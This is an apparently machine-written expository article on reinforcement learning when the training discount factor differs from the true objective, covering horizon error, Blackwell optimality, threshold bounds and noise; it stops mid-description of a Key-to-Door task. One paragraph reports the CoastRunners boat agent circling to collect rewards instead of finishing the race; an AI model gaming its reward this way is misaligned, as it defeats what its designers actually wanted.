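# Training with a discount factor that differs from the true objective

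## The training discount factor and the true objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each action yields a numerical reward and also changes the agent's next situation, so a good choice may bring its reward only much later. Most algorithms weigh rewards at different times with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35 per cent of its full value, and a reward a hundred steps away at about 0.003 per cent.

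The people who set the task often value rewards quite differently from the way the algorithm discounts them. A warehouse manager wants low costs over the whole year, and someone who builds a game-playing program wants a high final score. The true objective is the measure by which they will judge the result, and the training discount factor is the γ that the algorithm uses. When the two don't match, the algorithm can do exactly what its designers proved it would do and still return behaviour that its users would reject.

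### Scoring a policy

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and an expected reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Solving an MDP means finding the best policy, which requires a score for comparing policies.

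Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, begin with the most intuitive score, the expected total reward. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for the average over everything that chance might do when the agent starts in state s and follows π:

V_total(π, s) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]

For a game that ends, this works. In a task without an end the sum usually grows for ever, and two policies that both score infinity cannot be ranked, even if one of them earns ten times as much per step as the other. Ronald Howard's answer, in 1960, was to examine the average reward per step, also called the gain:

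g(π, s) = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) ]

The gain is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. It takes no account of anything that happens during a merely finite stretch of time, so a slow start costs nothing. Richard Bellman and, after him, David Blackwell studied the other way out, the discounted value:

V_γ(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

If no reward is larger than r_max, this sum can never exceed r_max/(1−γ).

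The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 20 steps for γ = 0.95, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still matter. At γ = 0.95, those after step 20 carry 36 per cent of the total weight, and the remaining weight drops below 1 per cent only after 90 steps. At γ = 0.99 that takes 459 steps.

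### Inherent and artificial discounting

Sometimes the discount factor γ is part of the task itself. Dewanto and Gallagher call this inherent discounting and describe two sources of it. One is time preference. Money now is worth more than money later, and a discount factor γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, which is about 5.3 per cent for γ = 0.95. The other is the risk that the run ends early. Suppose an outside event, such as someone switching off the robot or the engine failing, ends the run with probability 1−γ at each step, whatever the agent does. A reward t steps ahead then arrives with probability γ^t, and the expected total reward up to the end of the run is exactly V_γ. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a single constant γ may misrepresent the risk if the chance of termination depends on where the agent is or what it does.

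With inherent discounting, the task has a true discount factor, γ_true, and an algorithm that trains with γ = γ_true optimizes the true objective. Artificial discounting applies the same formula to a task with no preference or risk that calls for discounting, so the factor is part of the solution method. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes it as a "typically unphysical" hyperparameter, which engineers have to tune because the task does not determine its value.

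There are three reasons to add a discount factor. The first is that it keeps sums of rewards bounded. The second concerns the Bellman update, the central step in most of these algorithms, which replaces the estimated value of a state with the best obtainable sum of the immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the advantages of discounting that it makes this update a contraction. This means that if two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state, one update leaves them at most γd apart, so repeated updates approach the single correct solution from any starting guess. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the plain counterpart of this procedure for average reward has no such guarantee, and that average-reward theory must also distinguish between kinds of MDP, for instance by whether every policy ends up in the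 same set of states or could get stuck in one of several. The discounted theory holds for all of them. The third reason is that discounting reduces noise in training. Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means they update a value estimate using their own estimate for the next state. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the variance of such updates grows sharply as γ nears 1, which makes training unstable and convergence slow. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as a general observation that learners built on neural networks are much more stable with a lowered γ, even when the objective has no discounting.

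These are good reasons of convenience, but none of them suggests that the user wanted the discounted optimum.

### Training on one measure, judging by another

The mismatch is standard practice. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives the example of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that has served as a test bed for over a decade. Researchers train agents on it with discounted rewards but report the undiscounted score per episode. Castro allows that this may even be desirable as a kind of test condition, and it does make agents with different discount factors comparable. But most of the agents optimise a different objective from the one reported. He asks that papers state both the γ used in training and the γ used in evaluation (which would be 1 for Atari). His underlying point is that optimality depends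 on γ. The same algorithm run with two discount factors aims at two different policies, and nobody can say which is better without an outside standard.

Tasks that never end show the same pattern. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by average reward but trains them with well-known discounted algorithms, partly because researchers understand those better. The paper also defends this choice theoretically by pointing out that once γ is close enough to 1, every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average reward. How close γ must be depends on the task.

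*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the performance metric, which is the true objective, from the learning metric, which the agent optimises. It defines the metric gap as how much worse the best policy under the learning metric scores on the performance metric than the best policy for that metric. When the two metrics differ only in their discounting, "horizon error" is a more descriptive name for this gap. Horizon error remains even with perfect knowledge of the task, whereas estimation error comes from learning with finite, noisy data or with a function approximator (typically a neural network) that cannot represent the values exactly.

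### Stay or walk

A very small task can produce a large horizon error. This example is adapted from *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019). An agent stands at one end of a corridor. It can stay there and collect a reward of 0.1 per step forever, or it can walk 100 steps with no reward to a place where it collects 1 per step forever. The task is deterministic and fully observable.

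Walking has the higher average reward, since it yields 1 per step in the long run and staying yields 0.1. Walking also collects more total reward in any run of 112 steps or more, because in T steps the agent that walks collects T − 100 and the agent that stays collects 0.1T. After 1,000 steps, the agent that walks has collected 900 and the agent that stays has collected 100.

Under discounting, staying is worth 0.1/(1−γ). Walking is worth γ^100/(1−γ), because its rewards start 100 steps later. Staying is therefore better exactly when γ^100 < 0.1, which means γ is below 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977.

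| Training discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of staying | Value of walking | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0003 | stay |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.118 | stay |
| 0.98 | 50 | 5.0 | 6.63 | walk |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 36.6 | walk |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 905 | walk |

With γ = 0.95, the agent stays where it is forever and earns a tenth of the attainable average reward. This can happen even when the agent has an exact model of the rewards and transitions and exact value estimates, so more data or a larger network would not change its choice. The algorithm has converged correctly, but it is maximizing discounted reward rather than average reward.

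The effective horizon at the switching point is only about 44 steps, less than half the length of the walk, because the distant reward is ten times as large as the nearby one, which makes up for part of the discounting. If the nearby reward were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the switch would come at γ = 0.955. If it stayed at 0.1 but the corridor were 1,000 steps long, the switch would come at γ = 0.9977. So a reasonable discount factor depends on the relative size of the rewards as well as the length of the task. The choice stays the same for every γ between the switching point and 1, and the term "Blackwell optimal" in Denis's title refers to this stability.

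Denis uses the example to ask what people mean when they call a discount factor myopic. Everyone applies the word to γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next reward, but from the start of the corridor an agent with γ = 0.97 acts exactly the same way. Each agent has found an optimal policy for its own γ, so neither search failed. He argues that people who call the discount factor myopic are judging it by a standard outside the algorithm, and that the discounted sum is only a surrogate for what the designers want.

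Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the same point with an even smaller task in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. The agent chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. A low γ favours the immediate reward, while a high enough γ favours the later one. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate discounted values and choose the action with the highest estimate. Naik and colleagues write that for these algorithms the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

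When the task involves costs, the loss can be unlimited. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line of six squares numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at square 5. A step from square x costs x + 1, and costs stop at the goal, so the trip from square 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at square 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step, which adds up to infinity. Discounting makes that total finite. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for pushing against the wall and 11.4 for the trip, so a robot that minimises discounted cost stays at square 0. It makes the five-step trip only if γ is above about 0.916, an effective horizon of about 12 steps. Georgiev and colleagues also prove a general version: if a task has both a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, some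 choice of costs and discount factor makes it optimal to loop forever. They concede that discounting may suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but they consider it dangerous for robotics.

Denis suggests that this may also have happened outside constructed examples, in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, where an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a faulty reward function. Denis thinks it could equally be seen as another case of the corridor problem, with a small reward close by, a larger one far off and a γ too low for the agent to pursue the larger one. This is a conjecture about CoastRunners, since his own experiments use a small artificial MDP.

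### The opposite error

A higher γ is not always safer, as the corridor shows when the discounting is inherent. Suppose that at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that someone shuts the agent down for good, so that γ_true = 0.95. The agent's chance of surviving the 100-step walk is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Staying is the right policy, with an expected total of 2.0. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 walks down the corridor instead, for an expected total of 0.118. It loses 94 per cent of what it could have expected by staying, slightly more than the 90 per cent of average reward that the agent with the low γ gave up.

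An artificial discount factor can also multiply an inherent one. Suppose the shutdown risk is 2 per cent per step, so that γ_true = 0.98 and walking is correct, with a value of 6.63 against 5.0 for staying. If the training runs include the random shutdowns, the plain sum of rewards already measures the true objective and needs no further discounting. An engineer who still leaves γ at 0.99 weights a reward t steps ahead by (0.98 × 0.99)^t = 0.9702^t. The agent then stays, because the product of the two factors is below the switching point of 0.977, even though each factor alone is above it.

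## When the discounted optimum is the wrong policy: exact results

When the agent knows the task perfectly and has unlimited computing time, only horizon error remains. For a finite MDP, one can compute exactly which discount factors lead to the wrong policy, and bound how close to 1 the threshold may be above which none do.

### Why the best policy changes with γ

For a fixed policy π, the value of each state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With N states, this gives N linear equations in N unknowns. Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as a ratio of two determinants, both polynomials in γ, so the discounted value V_γ(π, s) is a rational function of γ. The corridor values 0.1/(1−γ) for staying and γ^100/(1−γ) for walking are simple cases.

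The difference between the values of two policies is also a rational function, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking can change at only finitely many discount factors. At each discount factor, at least one of these policies is optimal for the discounted sum. As Dewanto and Gallagher recount, Smallwood concluded in 1966 that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it.

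*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) reuses a small example from Mahadevan in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two round trips. The printer loop takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last, an average of 2 per step. (The paper prints 10 for the mail reward, but then both loops would have the same average and the printer loop would have the higher discounted value at every γ.)

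The discounted value of repeating the printer loop forever is 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵), and for the mail loop it is 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰). Since 1−γ¹⁰ = (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), the printer loop has the higher value exactly when

1 + γ⁵ > 4γ⁵, that is, γ < 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803.

At γ = 0.8 the printer loop still has a slightly higher discounted value than the alternative, 3.05 against 3.01. At γ = 0.9 its value is lower, 8.0 against 11.9. The horizon error disappears abruptly as γ rises. Every γ from just above 0 to 0.80 yields the same policy, which loses half of the attainable average reward, and at γ = 0.81 there is no loss.

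### Blackwell optimality and the threshold

Because there are finitely many switching points, some policy is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. A Blackwell optimal policy is always average optimal, but an average optimal policy need not be Blackwell optimal.

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which *every* discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, introduced it because earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had relied on a weaker quantity: the point from which one particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. Above that point, another policy may still tie with the right one. They give an example in which the agent acts once and then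 collects whatever follows:

| Action | Rewards at steps 0, 1, 2 | Discounted value | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 |

Action A is optimal up to γ = 1/4, B is optimal between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. At exactly γ = 3/4, C ties with A at a value of 1, so a solver may return C. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 3/4, although A is optimal from 1/2. An isolated tie like this would hardly matter in practice, but it matters for a theorem guaranteeing that any exact solver returns the right policy.

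The interval between 1/4 and 1/2 is more troubling because, judged by total reward, training with γ = 0.2 gives the best action and training with γ = 0.4 gives the worst. At 0.4, the reward of 6 counts for 2.4, while the penalty of 8 one step later counts for only 1.28. The higher discount factor gives the reward enough weight to attract the agent but gives the penalty too little weight to deter it.

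So raising γ does not always give a better policy while γ is below the threshold, and the optimal policy can switch back and forth many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of switching points, placed anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a task with two policies that alternate as the unique optimum at exactly those points. They construct the task from two actions. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other starts a fixed sequence of rewards. The discounted value of the sequence is a polynomial in γ with the rewards as coefficients, so it is enough to choose a polynomial that crosses 1 at the desired points. For switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The immediate reward, which has the higher undiscounted total, is optimal at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the sequence is optimal at 0.3 and 0.7.

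In this task the two values differ by only about 0.004 at γ = 0.3 and 0.7, so an algorithm with appreciable error would miss some of the switches. But the theorem shows that if performance falls when γ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, it won't necessarily be worse still at 0.9, even when every solution is exact.

### Gain, bias and remainder

Why does the right policy eventually win? The answer lies in an expansion of the discounted value around γ = 1, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Blackwell's 1962 paper:

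V_γ(π, s) = g(π, s)/(1−γ) + b(π, s) + e(π, s, γ)

The first term is the gain multiplied by the effective horizon. The second term, b, is the bias, which is the total amount by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the gain when the agent starts in s. If the running total keeps oscillating, b is its long-run average. The remainder e goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

Another of Schneckenreither's examples shows the terms separately. One policy yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another yields 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both have a gain of 1. Their discounted values are

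1/(1−γ) + 1/(1+γ) and 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1+γ).

As γ approaches 1, the second terms approach 0.5 and −0.5, which are the biases. At γ = 0.99 the values are about 100.5 and 99.5. The two policies have the same average reward, but the one that collects its reward earlier has the higher bias.

Veinott built a whole ladder of criteria from this expansion in 1969. A policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every other policy π and every state s

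lim (γ → 1) of (1−γ)^(−n) · [ V_γ(π*, s) − V_γ(π, s) ] ≥ 0.

For n = −1 the difference is multiplied by 1−γ, which leaves only the gains, so (−1)-discount optimality is average optimality. For n = 0 the bias breaks ties between policies with equal gain. For n = 1 the leading part of the remainder breaks ties between policies with equal gain and bias, and so on. Each level implies all the levels below it. A policy that satisfies every level is Blackwell optimal, and in a task with N states, satisfying level N − 2 is enough.

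The ladder also includes maximising total reward, which is the same as 0-discount optimality when a task is certain to end whatever the agent does and gives no reward afterwards. Every policy then has a gain of 0 and a bias equal to its expected total reward. In the three-action task above, average reward is 0 for every action, so it cannot rank them, but the biases are 1, −2 and 8/9.

The expansion also gives a rough estimate of how large γ must be. If one policy has the higher gain and the other the higher bias, the higher-gain policy is preferred once the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds roughly the difference in bias divided by the difference in gain. At the start of the printer and mail loops, the expansion gives values of 1/(1−γ) − 2 for the printer and 2/(1−γ) − 9 for the mail, so it predicts a switch at an effective horizon of 7 steps, or γ ≈ 0.857. The true switch comes at about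 5 steps, or γ ≈ 0.8, where the remainder is still too large to ignore. The expansion is accurate close to γ = 1 but doesn't give the exact threshold.

### No fixed discount factor works for every task

Higher discount factors also give the wrong policy if the printer and mail loops are longer. If the loops take 500 and 1,000 steps instead of 5 and 10, with the same rewards, the discounted optimum switches from the printer loop to the mail loop at γ = 3^(−1/500), or about 0.998. An agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the printer loop forever and again earn half of what it could. In the 1993 work that proposed the average-reward algorithm R-learning, Schwartz pointed out that any fixed γ below 1 gives the wrong policy on some task.

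A designer who knows something about the task is better placed, but may need to know a great deal. Denis studies what he calls distracting long-horizon problems, a general version of the corridor with a small reward r per step at one end, a large reward R per step at the other and D steps between them. The threshold is

(r/R)^(1/D).

A designer who knows all three quantities can compute it and choose a safe γ. Denis shows that knowing any two is not enough. If the designer knows that the rewards are 0.1 and 1 and chooses γ = 0.999, the choice fails when the distance is 2,302 steps or more. If the designer knows that the distance is 100 steps and the large reward is 1, the same γ fails when the small reward is above 0.999^100, or about 0.905.

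The agent forgoes 90 per cent of the attainable average reward in the first case but less than 10 per cent in the second, because there it stays with the small reward only if r is greater than γ^D · R. A designer who knows the distance can therefore at least limit the relative loss in this class of problems without knowing either reward.

Denis also proposes a measure of the loss that does not depend on the training discount factor alone. Let β be a Blackwell optimal policy and γ* the discount factor from which β stays optimal. For a policy π trained with γ, let γ′ be the larger of γ and γ*. The Blackwell regret is then

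R_B(π) = E[ V_γ′(β, s) − V_γ′(π, s) ],

averaged over the possible starting states. Ordinary regret compares π with the best policy for the training γ, whereas Blackwell regret is supposed to catch an exact solver whose γ was too low. Denis calls any γ below γ* myopic and writes that a policy optimal for a myopic γ must have positive Blackwell regret.

This is too strong, because a discount factor below γ* can still give the right action, as γ = 0.2 does in Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, where γ* = 0.5. Evaluating the policies at γ* itself is also a problem, because their values often cross there. In the stay-or-walk corridor, both choices are worth about 4.4 at γ* = 0.977, so an agent that starts at the near end and stays there has zero Blackwell regret, even though it loses nine tenths of the average reward. Evaluating both policies at any γ above γ* would reveal the loss.

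### Bounding the threshold with polynomials

To choose a γ above the threshold, it's enough to know an upper bound on the threshold. Finding such a bound requires assumptions about the rewards and transition probabilities. In Denis's formula, the threshold approaches 1 as the small reward approaches the large one, so no bound below 1 holds for arbitrary real rewards. The usual assumption is that the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. This also covers fractional rewards, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

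Grand-Clément and Petrik set the values of two policies equal and clear the denominators, which gives a polynomial equation in γ. Every switching point between those policies is a root of the polynomial, and so is γ = 1, because both denominators vanish there. The polynomial has degree 2N − 1, and multiplying it by a power of the common denominator gives it integer coefficients. Rump proved in 1979 that any two different roots of an integer polynomial are separated by a minimum distance that depends on the degree and the size of the coefficients. The last switching point must therefore be at least this far from 1.

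The bound needs no assumption about which states are reachable from which, but it is enormous. For a deterministic task with 10 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it allows an effective horizon of about 10^154 steps. The bound is still useful in theory because the number of digits needed to write down such a γ grows only polynomially with the size of the task, which lets linear programming find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time. It doesn't help methods whose running time grows with 1/(1−γ) itself.

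In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) drastically reduce this number. (They credit Andersson and Miltersen (2009) with the first bound based on root separation.) Their theorems cover two-player games where each state belongs to one player, and an MDP is the single-player case. The improvement has three parts.

The proof needs to compare only pairs of policies that differ in a single state, because a policy is discounted optimal exactly when no change of action in one state improves it. The Blackwell threshold must therefore be a root of the polynomial for one of these pairs, which has degree at most N − 1.

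They also replace γ by the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which is 0 when γ is 1. A bound of Cauchy's then limits how close a positive root can come to 0. Suppose no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value. Dividing by a power of ρ makes the constant term a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. At a root, the other terms must cancel it. Their sum is at most H(ρ + ρ² + …) = Hρ/(1−ρ) for ρ below 1, so ρ is at least 1/(H+1).

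What remains is to keep H small. Allamigeon and colleagues do this by counting: each coefficient corresponds to a weighted count of tree-like graphs on the states. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, they obtain

1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(N−1) · C(N+1, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋)

at the threshold. The effective horizon is 1 + 1/ρ. For the deterministic 10-state task the bound is now 1,849 steps instead of 10^154. Their bounds on the degree and the coefficients are essentially tight, so a substantial improvement would have to use more of the structure of these polynomials or abandon the approach.

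### Growth with the number of states

How fast the necessary horizon grows depends on whether the task is deterministic and whether the designer wants an average optimal or a Blackwell optimal policy. In the table, c is a positive constant that may differ between entries.

| Task | Policy sought | Effective horizon that always suffices | Effective horizon that some tasks require |
|---|---|---|---|
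| Deterministic | average optimal | order of W · N³ | order of W · N |
| Deterministic | Blackwell optimal | exp(c · √N · log N), for fixed W | W · exp(c · (N log N)^(1/3)) |
| Stochastic | average optimal | order of W · M^(N−1) · C(N+1, k) | (2W−1) · M^(N−1) |
| Stochastic | Blackwell optimal | order of W · M^(N−1) · C(N+1, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋) | (2W−1) · M^(N−1) |

The cubic bound for deterministic tasks goes back to Zwick and Paterson in 1996, and Allamigeon and colleagues recover it as a special case. Roughly, the cube arises because every policy in a deterministic task ends in a loop of at most N states, so its gain is a fraction with a denominator of at most N. Two different gains therefore differ by at least about 1/N², while the biases differ by at most on the order of W · N. Dividing the difference in bias by the difference in gain gives W · N³. The lower figure in the same row follows from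 Denis's formula with rewards of W − 1 and W at opposite ends of a corridor.

Blackwell optimality is harder because it also requires breaking ties between policies with the same average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues turn a polynomial into a task. In one state, the agent either waits for a reward of 0 or goes round a loop whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients. Going round is better exactly when the polynomial is positive at the discount factor, so the threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1. A hard task therefore needs a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients and a root extremely close to 1. The polynomials they construct are also zero at 1, so the rewards round the loop add up to zero. Waiting and going round therefore have the same average reward, and someone interested only in average reward doesn't need the long horizon to choose between them.

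The upper bound in that row comes from the n-discount hierarchy. In deterministic tasks, the polynomials have such small coefficients that any root at 1 has limited multiplicity. For fixed W, a policy therefore needs to satisfy only about √N levels of the hierarchy to be Blackwell optimal. A gap remains between the exponents √N · log N and (N log N)^(1/3), and Allamigeon and colleagues call closing it an important open problem.

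With random transitions, the effective horizon needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the task behind the last two lower bounds, with coin flips (M = 2) and W = 1, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 to start a run of flips. Heads moves it one state further, and tails sends it back to the start. After N − 1 heads in a row, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds, so its average reward is 1, against 0 for resting. But its expected loss before succeeding is about 2^(N−1), and if its effective horizon is shorter than that, it prefers to rest. The threshold is roughly 1,000 steps with 11 states and roughly a billion with 31.

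Trying and resting differ in average reward, so this task requires an exponential horizon even if the designer cares only about the average. In 2013, Boros, Elbassioni, Gurvich and Makino had already found tasks where the horizon needed for average optimality grows on the order of 2^(n/3), with a number of states proportional to n, even though only one state has random transitions.

For stochastic tasks and average optimality, the number k in the table depends on how many separate groups of states the agent can get trapped in. It is at most 3 if every policy leads to a single such group, and it never exceeds (N + 1)/2. The factor M^(N−1) remains in either case. For Blackwell optimality, the upper and lower bounds depend on M in the same way but differ by a factor of order 2^N/√N.

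The introduction of the 2026 paper gives exp(c√n log n) as the worst order of the known upper bounds, and soon afterwards a lower bound of order 2^(n/3). In the theorems, the upper bound applies to deterministic tasks with a fixed W, and the lower bound applies to stochastic tasks. Both cannot hold for the same tasks, because 2^(n/3) eventually exceeds exp(c√n log n).

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

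All of these upper bounds hold for the hardest task with a given N, W and M, so they can be far above the threshold for a particular task. For example, the stay-or-walk corridor has 101 states and, when scaled to whole numbers, rewards of 1 and 10. The deterministic bound guarantees average optimality there at an effective horizon of about 6.9 million steps, but the actual switch comes at 44 steps.

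For stochastic tasks, the bound can even depend on how the model is written down. Allamigeon and colleagues note that M arises naturally when the transition probabilities are frequencies in a dataset. With 1,000 observations of each action in each state, M is 1,000, and for 50 states the factor M^(N−1) is 10^147, which is far too large to use for setting γ. Ten times as many observations would multiply the factor by another 10^49, although the task is the same.

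The lower bounds prove that hard tasks exist, but not how common they are. The coin-flip task needs a long chain in which one failure undoes all previous progress, and the hard deterministic tasks need rewards that cancel almost perfectly. Allamigeon and colleagues mention 2024 work by Loff and Skomra that bounds the threshold of deterministic tasks only in probability. Such a bound is closer to what a designer would want to know about a typical task, but it guarantees nothing about a particular one.

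A threshold also doesn't show how much a discount factor below it hurts performance. Below the threshold, the discounted optimum may be far worse than the right policy, almost as good, or identical to it, as at γ = 0.2 in the three-action example. A class of realistic tasks with a provably moderate threshold would help designers most. Among the main open questions, Allamigeon and colleagues list the search for classes in which 1/(1−γ) at the threshold grows only polynomially.

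## Small distant rewards and noise

A discount factor above the Blackwell threshold guarantees the right policy only if the value estimates are exact. Learned estimates contain error, and a distant reward may contribute less to an estimate than the error does. The learner then misses the reward even when pursuing it is optimal for the discount factor in use.

A reward of size R that arrives d steps after an action adds γ^d · R to the action's value. If the estimates can be off by ε, the error hides the reward as soon as γ^d · R falls below ε, which happens beyond

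d = ln(R/ε) / ln(1/γ).

With a reward of 1 and an error of 0.01, the reward disappears beyond about 90 steps at γ = 0.95, about 458 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 steps at γ = 0.999. (An error that is the same for every action in a state does no harm, because the agent only compares the actions with one another.)

Better estimates extend this range slowly. Cutting the error to a tenth adds 45 steps at γ = 0.95 and 229 steps at γ = 0.99. When the error comes from random noise and the learner averages independent samples, cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. At γ = 0.95, each additional 45 steps therefore requires 100 times as much data.

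### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying all rewards by 100 usually doesn't make a small distant reward easier to distinguish from noise, because the noise in the rewards grows by the same factor. A distant reward that counted for 0.005 now counts for 0.5, but noise of 0.01 in the estimate becomes 1, so the reward is still half as large as the noise. Approximation error often scales in the same way. If a linear approximator is trained on rewards 100 times larger, its estimates and their errors are also 100 times larger.

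In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Harm van Seijen and two colleagues made the rewards 100 times larger on a small task with a linear approximator. The performance curves stayed roughly the same.

Rescaling does help when the error has a fixed size, for example when a program rounds all values to two decimal places or stops learning once its corrections fall below a fixed tolerance. It can also affect how well a deep network trains, since van Seijen and colleagues note that the more advanced optimisation techniques used there are sensitive to the scale of the values. But rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the reward to the noise in the data. Enlarging only the distant reward would improve that ratio, but it would also change the task and possibly its optimal policy.

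### How much noise a higher γ lets in

Raising γ gives more weight to the distant reward, but also to the noise in all later rewards. *Separating value functions across time-scales* warns that this extra variance is a possible drawback of avoiding horizon error. A simple calculation illustrates how the two effects balance, though it doesn't model any particular algorithm.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of an action by averaging sampled returns, where a return is the discounted sum of all rewards from that point on. The action brings one extra reward of 1, d steps later. Every reward, at every step forever, also contains independent noise with variance σ². The noise at step t has weight γ^t in the return, so it adds γ^(2t) · σ² to the variance. The total is

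σ² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²).

The signal is the weight of the extra reward, γ^d. The squared signal divided by the noise variance is therefore

γ^(2d) · (1−γ²) / σ².

The first factor rises with γ and the second falls. Setting x = γ², we maximise x^d · (1−x), whose derivative is zero at x = d/(d+1), so the best discount factor is the square root of d/(d+1). For d = 100 this is about 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of about 200 steps. In general, the best effective horizon is roughly twice the distance to the reward.

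For a reward 100 steps away, the ratio is about 780 times higher at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.95. For a reward one step away, it is about 4.5 times higher at γ = 0.95. The ratios are equal at a distance between 19 and 20 steps. The table shows roughly how many independent returns the agent must average before the signal is as large as the standard error of the estimate, with σ = 1.

| Distance to the reward | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
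|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 11 | 51 | 101 | 501 |
| 20 steps | 80 | 75 | 123 | 521 |
| 100 steps | 293,000 | 375 | 273 | 611 |

A horizon that is too short increases the amount of data needed far more than one that is too long. When the reward is 100 steps away, the best effective horizon is 200 steps. An effective horizon of 20 requires over a thousand times as much data as the best one, while 2,000 requires only about four times as much. By this calculation, it is better to guess high when you don't know how far away the important rewards are.

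The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across steps and has the same variance at every step, that only one reward depends on the action, and that the agent averages complete returns without bootstrapping. It covers only whether the agent can detect the distant reward, and leaves out horizon error.

The most important assumption is that the noise continues after the reward has arrived. Suppose instead that the episode ends with the reward. The variance is then σ² · (1 + γ² + … + γ^(2d)), and the squared signal divided by the variance becomes

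1 / [σ² · (1 + γ^(−2) + γ^(−4) + … + γ^(−2d))].

This increases up to γ = 1, where the agent needs only 101 returns for a reward 100 steps away. In this calculation, discounting helps only against noise that comes after the payoff. Noise before the payoff has a larger weight than the payoff, so a lower γ makes it a bigger problem.

### Random rewards between an action and its payoff

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) studies noise of this second kind in policy-gradient learning. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy directly. In its basic form, it makes each action in an episode more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it. An early action therefore gets credit for every later reward, including rewards it did not affect.

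Their tasks have three phases. In one of them, Key-to-Door, the agent first has five seconds to pick up a key. It then spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples for points. Finally it faces a locked door, and if it has the key, it can go through and collect 10 points. Having the key doesn't affect anything in the apple phase.

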